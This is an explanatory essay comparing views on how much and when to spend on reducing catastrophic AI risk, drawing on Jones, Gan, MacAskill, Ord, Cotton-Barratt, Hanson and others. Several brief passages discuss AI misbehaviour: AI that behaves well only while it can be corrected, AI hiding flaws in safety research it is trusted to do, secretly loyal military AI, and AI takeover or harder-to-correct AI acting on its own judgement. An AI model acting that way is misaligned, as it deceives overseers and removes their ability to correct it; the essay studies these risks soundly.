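Even with perfect information about AI, a government could make the wrong decision by considering it in isolation. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) describes two catastrophes that would each halve future consumption. Society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one, but only 60% to prevent both. If preventing each costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But once society has paid for the first, the second is worth only a third of remaining consumption, which is less than the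 35% it costs. The best policy is therefore to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

Dealing with the worst threat first isn't always the best plan either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which it is best to prevent the two lesser ones and not the worst.

These difficulties arise when the projects are large compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package costs a little over 1% of one year's GDP, spread over ten years, so an ordinary cost-benefit test should work reasonably well. Jones's spending figures are much larger. If engineered pandemics and nuclear war each posed the same risk as AI in his baseline, the spending justified by three separate calculations would total almost half of GDP.

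In Martin and Pindyck's example, catastrophes reduce consumption, so a second threat makes it more valuable to prevent the first, since people in a poorer future need each dollar more. Deaths can have the opposite effect, because a person saved from an AI catastrophe might die in a pandemic soon afterwards, which makes saving them worth less. Jones says his model could allow for this, but expects it to make little difference if the other risks are small.

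### Chips, researchers and time

More money may not help much if something other than funding limits safety work. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If so, the main sacrifice for safety would be the forgone benefits of AI. Danial Lashkari, in a *Discussion* of Jones's paper, also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. Jones takes AI development as given in this paper, but his 2024 paper asked how much risk the economic growth from AI is worth.

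Computing power is one scarce input that a lab could move to safety research straight away. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, getting from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of losing control during that time. Gan takes the 75% figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate.

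Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Safety's share could then rise from 5% to 14.77% throughout that period. If the lab does more of the extra safety work early, when it can protect against more of the remaining danger, a 75% chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%.

These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns. Doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. He sets the overall rate of learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which means his estimate of what research would achieve rests on a judgement about the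 effect of a pause. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

Gan also asks whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from the work on stronger models. If finishing that work would soon free a lot of computing power for customers, delaying it would hurt them more than taking some of their computing power now. If customers could use less than 63.5% of the lab's computing power afterwards, some of the extra should also come from the work on stronger models.

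The share of research resources that AI labs actually devote to safety seems to be low. Gan reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of 2026, compared with about 9% at his hypothetical lab before any increase. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

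### Recommended and current spending

Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. That is probably too low now, especially if it should include what companies spend on the safety of their own models. A lab that spent $5 billion a year on research computing and gave 6% of it to safety would spend $300 million by itself. But Jones's figures are so much larger than current spending that an underestimate of this kind hardly matters. The table converts his percentages into dollars at a US GDP of about $31 trillion.

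| Spending on AI risk | Share of US GDP | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending, according to Shulman and Thornley | 0.0003% | under $100 million |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | 0.003% | up to $1 billion |
| Jones's short sum, with the cost spread over ten years | 0.18% | $56 billion |
| Jones's short sum as published | 1.8% | $560 billion |
| Average of Jones's simulations | 8.1% | $2.5 trillion |
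| Jones's baseline | 15.8% | $4.9 trillion |

Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would raise spending to about ten times their estimate of the current level, which a government could do within an ordinary budget. Spending 1% of GDP would be a much larger undertaking. Lashkari notes that the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on climate change, and that AI investment was about 1% of GDP when he discussed the paper.

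Governments have not spent this way on other extinction risks. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defence to lower the chance of a strike wiping out the country's population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of around $750,000 per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a catastrophe ten years away. She suggests people may not think of extinction as the sum of everyone's deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

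Chevalier also thinks countries may leave others to pay for prevention, and that this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. No country profits from an approaching asteroid, but if the United States restricted AI development, other countries might speed up theirs to gain the economic benefits. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had kept up planetary defence spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

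## The view that survival is not the only long-term aim

MacAskill and Assadi give full weight to future generations, whom Shulman and Thornley leave out of their calculations. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that people who care about the far future should pursue trajectory change as well as try to prevent existential catastrophe. Trajectory change means a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

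### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts:

value of action *x* = (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

A person's action *x* is compared with a baseline *b*, in which the person wastes the time or money instead. *Px* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if the person takes the action, and *Kx* is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe occurs. *Pb* and *Kb* are the same quantities for the baseline. A future with an existential catastrophe is assigned a value of zero.

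The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if humanity avoids catastrophe.

Reducing existential risk can conflict with improving the long-term trajectory. Suppose small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that they do so this century. A strong world government would cut that chance to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If a future in which humanity survives without a world government is worth 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95. Maxipok still favours the world government, because a 5%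 loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

The result depends on the danger passing by itself. If the 1% risk came back every century, humanity would have only a 94% chance of surviving six centuries without a world government, and the 5% loss would be worth accepting.

Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so one wrong answer does not refute it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the paper, argues that maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a more exact claim, that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the far future, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. One can reject that claim and still find maxipok useful.

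### The Dichotomy assumption

The exact claim would hold if, whatever people do, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or close to some high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Differences within each group of futures would then be too small to matter much, so the only way to do a lot of good would be to make a high-value future more likely. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

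One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good society will end up close to the best one. A society above some moral threshold might settle near the ideal, much as an object that comes near enough to a planet falls into orbit or crashes. MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

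A subtler version of this defence is based on wealth. People benefit less and less as they spend more on themselves, so someone who owned whole star systems might spend nearly all of their resources on moral aims, even if they cared about those aims only a little. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to collect as many stars as possible. People may also have mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, this defence works only if most people with power accurately understand what makes the future good and are motivated to pursue it.

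Another defence is that value has an upper limit which many futures would come close to. A future might have a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy, with war over and the natural world restored. Few people would swap that for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that such a future already has a good share of all possible value. MacAskill and Assadi find this intuitive, but they point out that the limit would have to fall in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving societies to get near it but high enough that today's world isn't near it already.

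A limit on how good the future can be also does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. A hellish society ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then range from worthless to terrible, and making a terrible one less bad might be the best thing to do. MacAskill and Assadi add that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If goodness stops increasing near what one solar system can hold, but badness keeps increasing with size, then even a tiny chance of a universe full of suffering makes the expected value of survival negative. A limit on goodness alone therefore does not support maxipok.

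The last defence is that the best uses of resources might be far better than nearly all others. If some arrangement of matter produced a thousand times as much value per unit of energy as ordinary good lives, a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do so too. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best uses are that much better.

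*Against Maxipok* argues that even if this is true, Dichotomy may still be false, because different groups may divide up the universe. If people who want the best use of resources control 30% of them, the future gets roughly 30% of its possible value, and that figure changes with their share. A commenter on the paper replies that with a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, so nobody could easily change the total. That seems right if the groups choose independently, but a rule that bound all of them, such as one on how they may treat digital minds, would still change the average.

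MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that nobody knows which of these views is correct. If someone gives some weight to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of outcomes, their combined expectation includes many middling futures. One could object that people should act as if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better, because the stakes are higher if they are. But by that reasoning a hundred-thousandfold difference should count for even more, and so on without end.

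The most promising way to defend maxipok may be to adopt a weaker assumption from another comment on *Against Maxipok*, that most lock-ins leading away from the best futures would eliminate more than 90% of those futures' value. Such lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would already require preventing them. This argument would not cover a 5% loss like the one in the world-government case, but it could cover most real decisions.

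### How much better the future could be

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) opens a series of essays, mostly by MacAskill, that puts rough numbers on the comparison. It treats the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if humanity survives, relative to the best feasible future. Survival here means avoiding any existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

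Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, but a surviving future would be only 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would raise the expected value from 8% to 10% of the best feasible future, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

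The figure of 36 depends almost entirely on the 10% assumption. If surviving futures were 90% as good as possible, removing the risk would gain 18 points and perfecting the future would gain only eight. The comparison therefore depends on the same disputes as Dichotomy, especially whether the happy society of a hundred billion is nearly as good as the best possible future or only a tiny fraction as good.

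Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that the worlds people save from catastrophe may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible future, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe is then 95% likely to be in a badly run world, so the future they save is worth 1.9% on average, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

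In the same essay, Forethought guesses that improving surviving futures is about 100 times as large in scale as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplying these figures would make it 10 to 1,000 times as high a priority. Forethought concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark", and calls tractability the least certain of the three estimates.

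### Whether anything except extinction lasts

The argument for long-term aims other than survival depends on trajectory changes lasting. Extinction is permanent, but the effects of a treaty signed this decade might disappear long before most future people live.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that this objection also counts against work on AI takeover. An AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad for the far future must judge that civilisation worse than ours. Someone who can make that comparison should also be able to compare different human-run futures. MacAskill adds that human extinction might not leave the universe empty, because if most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Mogensen, by contrast,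 finds it plausible that a culture like ours would probably not evolve again.

MacAskill also expects advanced AI to remove the usual causes of change, such as rulers dying, successors wanting different things, and institutions drifting from their founders' purposes. A government could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and later reload the original to check that the systems in charge had kept their goals. Rulers could live indefinitely, and people could design their successors to share their values.

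A regime that could hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40, so it would not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, and he attributes most of that third to something other than human extinction or AI takeover.

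In the written debate *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Mogensen asked whether the case for aims beyond survival depends on lock-in happening soon, since values and institutions are otherwise much easier to reverse than extinction. MacAskill replied that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Both are relying on judgement, because nobody has seen a permanent regime. Even an AI with fixed goals might drift as new evidence changed how it understood them.

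### What advanced AI could lock in

The most familiar danger is a concentration of power. If AI progress became very fast, even a small lead could give one country or company a decisive advantage over everyone else. MacAskill thinks people who seize such power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator would also not need to listen to opposing views, which would make moral progress less likely.

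The legal status of digital minds could matter to even more beings. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans and live in many more environments. People who get used to owning digital beings may not want to stop. If digital beings could instead vote on equal terms, they would soon outnumber human voters and decide how society runs. MacAskill does not claim to know which arrangement is right, which is one reason he wants to avoid locking one in early.

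Space resources raise a similar problem on a larger scale. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. Star systems may also be easy to defend because they are so far apart. Whoever claimed them first could then keep them indefinitely and decide what happens there.

### How priorities within AI work would change

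Much work on AI safety aims to keep AI under human control, either by making it accept correction (corrigibility) or by making it unable to do harm even if it tries. Forethought wants more work on value alignment, which means giving AI good aims of its own. Leaders may rely on AI for advice, and an AI with good character could question a bad plan. If humans lost control, an AI that cared somewhat about people might let them keep a flourishing society on Earth while it settled space.

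An AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct, and Forethought accepts that the trade-offs with corrigibility could be major. Giving AIs too many rights too early could also make it easier for them to take control.

Work on preventing concentrated power would focus on who commands the AI as well as whether it obeys. One danger is a military AI that is secretly loyal to a single leader. Governments could test for hidden loyalties, buy military AI from several suppliers, and require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. A company or country that built superintelligence might become something close to a world government, so its internal rules would matter a great deal. MacAskill favours a project run by several countries, or by one country in which power is widely spread.

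Other proposals aim to keep choices open by slowing AI to allow more reflection, or by making new laws and treaties expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under temporary agreements, and their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought warns that many of its suggestions may prove misguided or even harmful.

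*Beyond Existential Risk* groups this work with preventing existential catastrophe under the name "grand challenges". These are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

### Knowing which way to push

Predicting that an event will have lasting effects is easier than knowing how to improve them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of a space treaty that blocks a better one, which superintelligence would have helped to write. An expiry date would reduce that risk, but the treaty might then lapse before it is needed. In Tremlett's symposium, the grantmaker Tyler John described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with a certain set of values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified.

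Survival is easier to agree on than other long-term aims. People who disagree about religion, democracy or the rights of machines mostly want to stay alive, so preventing extinction has wider support. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* observes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to lock in. People can also work on preventing extinction without knowing what an excellent future looks like.

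MacAskill accepts that survival has broader support, but argues for spending the next dollar on improving the future we would survive into. He expects governments and the public to spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious, while hardly anyone will pay to improve how distant galaxies are used. This is a good argument for funding some neglected work, especially research into what would help, but a weaker one for pushing particular laws, because a mistake there could last as long as a success. Forethought also concedes that new fields take years to build, so the work looks more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

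Some of this work may not need an argument about the far future. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that longtermism rarely determines his priorities among Forethought's topics, because those topics could matter enormously within our own lifetimes.

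## The view that most direct safety research can wait

Someone who wants society to put far more effort into AI risk still has to decide when that effort should come. One view is that people should spend the early years gaining money, skills and supporters, and leave most direct safety research until they can see the danger more clearly. Ord (2014) reached this conclusion in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* by asking how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done.

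### Ord's five effects

Of the five effects Ord describes, only nearsightedness favours waiting. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what work will help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later find that another risk was bigger, that policy mattered more than technical work, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Suppose there is a one-in-two chance each that she picked the right risk, that she picked the right approach to it, and that nobody else would have done the work. A year of her research is then worth an eighth of a year's work by someone who already knows the answers. If later tools double the speed of research, it is worth a sixteenth.

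The other effects favour early work. One is what Ord calls course setting. If effective altruists are training specialists in one risk when they will need generalists, noticing sooner means fewer people train for the wrong job. Another is self-improvement, which means gaining a lasting ability, such as by earning a university degree. This is worth more at the start of a career than near the end. Similarly, an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 gains the difference in every later year.

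Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. Recruiting can do much better, because recruits find further recruits, and Ord thinks an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. This growth slows once the most easily persuaded people have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

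Serial depth is the one effect that directly favours starting the research itself early. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, however many builders there are. If safety research also has many stages that must be done in order, a hundred researchers working for one year cannot replace ten researchers working for ten years. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

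Ord concludes that capacity building should come first and most direct research later. He finds it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or course setting produces ten times as much value. If both guesses are relative to later research, an early hour of growth work is worth more than a hundred early hours of research. He gives no calculation for either number.

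He does allow for some early research, to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject, or to give a movement a focus. A commenter on the Global Priorities Project's version of the essay thinks early research also has direct value, because trying to solve a problem teaches things that years of planning would not, and because somebody eventually has to do the work.

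### How the advice depends on dates

Ord relied on a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 174 experts. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median among a group of leading AI researchers was 2050. He therefore placed most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away.

The benefit of growing the movement first depends heavily on how far away human-level AI is. A movement that grows by 10% a year is 17 times as large after 30 years, but only a third larger after three. A shorter wait also makes nearsightedness less of a problem, because researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and it leaves less time for work that has to happen in stages. Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years can therefore accept everything Ord wrote about the five effects and still conclude that direct research should come now.

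Ord recommended a shift towards capacity building only "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. His essay gives people in 2026 little reason to keep waiting unless they think AI is still decades away.

A median date also doesn't show how likely AI is to come early. One comment on the Global Priorities Project's version of the essay points out that if AI does come early, few people will have worked on the problem beforehand, so each early researcher's contribution may count for more.

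### Saving money for later

Some people would wait much longer than Ord. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell suggests donors should consider investing their money for longer than a human lifetime. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years. Later donors will also know more. A donor 200 years ago did not know about germs and could not have bought bednets to prevent malaria.

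Trammell thinks influence over the distant future is cheap because most people care little about what happens after they die. A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% as much as owning it forever, so a buyer can get everything after the first century for about 10% of the full price. If the same ratio holds for the following century, everything after 200 years costs about 1% of the full price.

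Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, also considers how patient donors should respond to less patient ones, and concludes that they should usually invest most of what they have. Governments and other donors will often pay for urgent needs anyway. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, he thought patient donors should probably keep saving, because most of the damage would come within a few years and others were willing to spend money on the crisis. He thought they should wait until they were rich enough to do more about such crises, or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects.

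An AI catastrophe would have such effects, so a patient donor who thinks one may be close has good reason to spend now. The donor would also gain little by waiting, since money invested at 5% a year grows by only 63% in ten years.

A fund may not last for centuries. War, revolution or financial collapse could destroy it, or its trustees could drift from its purpose. If there is a 2% chance of this each year, the fund has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years. The expected return is still about 300 times the original sum, but only because the few funds that survive become enormous. That may not reassure donors who dislike relying on small chances of a huge payoff.

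Money for a movement can disappear much sooner. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) describes how effective altruists were just getting used to having far more money when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by a major donor, collapsed in 2022. It also predicts large new donations from people who work at AI companies. If those arrive, a dollar saved today will be less useful later because of diminishing returns, which is another reason to spend it now.

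### Whether this is the hinge of history

Saving is a mistake if the present offers much better opportunities than later times will. Parfit believed that we live during "the hinge of history", but MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argued that we probably do not. He took the hinge claim to mean that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He measured a time's influence by how much expected good people can do then by spending a given amount directly rather than investing it.

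If a trillion trillion people are yet to come, and you have no special reason to think you are unusual, the chance that you are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. Raising even the second figure to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the hinge claim, so he thought a mistake in the reasoning was more likely than the claim being true.

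He also argued from history. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and regarded slavery as natural. We would probably rather that person had left us their money than tried to do good with it. If knowledge and morals keep improving, our descendants may wish we had left our money to them.

MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must eventually slow down. Faster progress also makes people more likely to discover whichever technology decides the future. But he thought this period might last for centuries, which would give donors little reason to favour this century over the next.

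In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and spread through the galaxy, while Parfit was concerned that it might not. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the starting probability is at least one in 77,000. Raising it to one in ten requires a factor of about 8,000, which is still a large increase to justify with informal arguments but far smaller than a factor of 10 million.

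Mogensen also points out that people in 1600 were probably bad at investing for the future as well as at spending. If people have improved equally at both, the trend gives no reason to prefer saving.

MacAskill has since changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had informally compared predictions based on broad historical patterns with predictions based on a detailed understanding of what drives a particular trend, and that the second kind had done better on Covid-19, solar power and AI. He also thinks the next five to ten years are special because AI is going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledges that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, do not share many of his views.

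### Waiting for concrete systems

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that people can do much about a machine's failures before they know how it works. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he compares this to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers plan for accidents that never happen, but they start from a design and work out what would follow if a particular part broke. Hanson thought a hundred people would probably be enough to think about AI risk in the abstract, and that even ten might be.

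Hanson makes an exception for sudden progress. If human-level AI arrived all at once, at a random time and after an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving next year, and people would have to prepare immediately. But he expects AI to advance in many small steps, as most technologies have, so that people see problems while they are still small. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he gives the example of a taxi firm that would soon notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers.

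Hanson also worries about false alarms. If people hear for decades that the robots are about to take over, they may not listen when the danger is real.

In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks much too long. His argument about concrete systems does not depend on that date. Companies now sell AI agents that can do a day's skilled work, and researchers can study how these agents fail, so the argument supports a good deal of safety research today. It still counts against detailed work on machines that nobody can yet describe.

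*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that AI could pass human ability too quickly for experience with earlier systems to help. Gradual progress might not give a clear warning either, because an AI that behaves well only while people can correct it would still do its everyday work, such as sending taxis on time. Hanson thinks owners who test and monitor a valuable AI would probably notice if its goals had changed radically, but that depends on how good their tests are, and developing good tests is itself safety research.

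### Leaving the research to AI

A newer reason to wait is that AI systems may soon do most of the safety research. A lab that could run thousands of AI researchers might get more done in a few months than people now do in years, at a much lower cost per result. The AI researchers would also be studying systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so it would be easier to foresee which research will be useful. Bostrom also expects a burst of safety progress once human-level AI exists.

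AI can already do parts of this work. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that models were doing well on benchmarks of machine-learning research, and that the automation of AI research was "in sight". These benchmarks cover AI research in general. Safety research may be harder to automate, because checking whether a method will keep a more capable AI under control is much harder than checking whether a program runs faster.

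Having many AI researchers would not remove every delay. Suppose the work takes ten successive rounds of experiments, and each round needs two months of computing time. Even a million AI researchers would complete only six rounds in a year. They would also need computing power that the lab might prefer to use to build stronger models. Laws and treaties could take even longer. MacAskill expects human institutions to stay slow while technology speeds up.

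Safety research done late would also rely on AI systems that may not be safe. MacAskill thinks people can leave many, but not all, of the problems caused by rapid progress to an aligned superintelligence. They cannot leave alignment to it, because it will exist only if somebody has already solved alignment.

Weaker AI systems could still help, provided people can trust their work. An AI with goals of its own might hide flaws in its research, and an honest one might make mistakes that human reviewers cannot spot. Anyone who plans to rely on automated safety research therefore needs a way to check it, and people will have to develop at least the first version of that check themselves.

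## The view that safety work should start early

Researchers who start later may know far more about advanced AI, but they cannot help with a system that arrives before they begin. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015), Ord's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this is a reason to do more direct safety research early. He accepted most of the reasoning in Ord's essay on timing from the previous year, but thought that uncertainty about when the danger will come adds to the case for early research.

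### Who can work on an early threat

Cotton-Barratt compared two scenarios for roughly human-level AI. In one it arrives within 20 years, and in the other during the 50 years after that. In 2015 almost everyone thought the later scenario was much more likely. But if AI came later, many people would have decades to work on making it safe, whereas only people already working on safety could do much about early arrival, so each of them would do a larger share of the total work.

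The size of the share matters because of diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Solving it might take 100 researcher-years or 100,000. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, going from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000. One more researcher-year then adds ten times as much to that chance when the total will be 1,000 as when it will be 10,000.

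The comparison comes down to three ratios:

value of soon work / value of later work = (*pS* / *pL*) × (*nS* / *nL*) × (*rL* / *rS*)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done on it by the time AI arrives. The last ratio has "later" on top because extra work is worth less when the total is larger.

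Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. Their median estimates were that AI is 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later, and that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant if it arrives soon, since people can more easily see what would help with AI that is close. They also expected the later scenario to receive ten times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 gives 3.3, so an extra hour of work on the early scenario is worth about three times as much as an extra hour on the later one, even though the early scenario is much less likely.

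This calculation assumes that research today doesn't affect how much research other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a model with the opposite assumption, in which work on each scenario grows exponentially and raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher permanently. Under his assumption about diminishing returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. An hour of work therefore adds more to the chance of success in a scenario that has received less work, because it increases the total by a larger percentage. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the soon one. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable.

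He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The inputs varied a great deal from one researcher to another:

| Input | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon relative to later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work before AI arrives, later relative to soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work done so far, later relative to soon | 3 | 1–10 |

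Direct work on the soon scenario is worth about an eighth as much as work on the later one if every input is set to its lowest figure, and 153 times as much if every input is set to its highest. The growth model gives a range of 0.17 to 17. Cotton-Barratt also warned that his assumption about diminishing returns affects the answer considerably. If ten times as much total work made an extra hour about a third as valuable, instead of a tenth, the 3.3 would fall to about 1.

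He thought that work on the two scenarios was of broadly similar value, that people should probably put somewhat more effort into the earlier one than they did, and that work on the later one should mostly aim to attract more people. He also suspected that researchers avoid early scenarios for fear of looking foolish, since someone who spends 20 years preparing for a 1% chance will almost certainly seem in hindsight to have wasted that time.

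The probabilities have changed a lot since then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s. If there is a 60% chance that AI arrives within 20 years and a 20% chance that it arrives in the following 50, and the other medians are unchanged, the direct-work ratio rises from 3.3 to 45 and the growth ratio from 0.66 to 9. Preparing for early arrival is then the better choice in both models.

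The other inputs have probably changed too. Safety researchers now do much of their work on current models, so the soon scenario may have received more attention than the later one. If it has received three times as much, the growth ratio falls from 9 to 1.

### How fast to spend

Funders face a similar choice about money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly they should spend it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.)

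In their model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The funder can spend money on research, which includes technical knowledge and trained researchers, or on influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Both have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's budget produces only 23% more research or 15% more influence. Both also lose value over time, as methods go out of date and other companies overtake the ones the funder has persuaded.

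Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts barely help, later ones help a lot, and the gains shrink again once success is likely. Cook and Corlouer score a spending plan by multiplying the probability of arrival in each possible year by the chance of success in that year, then adding up the results. They apply a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work useless.

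The best plan depends on when AI is likely to arrive and how hard it is to make safe. If AI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of safety | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
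|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The difficulty of safety work has opposite effects at the two ends of the table because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AI is decades away, modest spending now achieves little, so the funder does better to save until it can afford enough work to reach the steep part of the curve. If safety is hard and AI is likely by 2030, the funder has no time to save and has to spend now.

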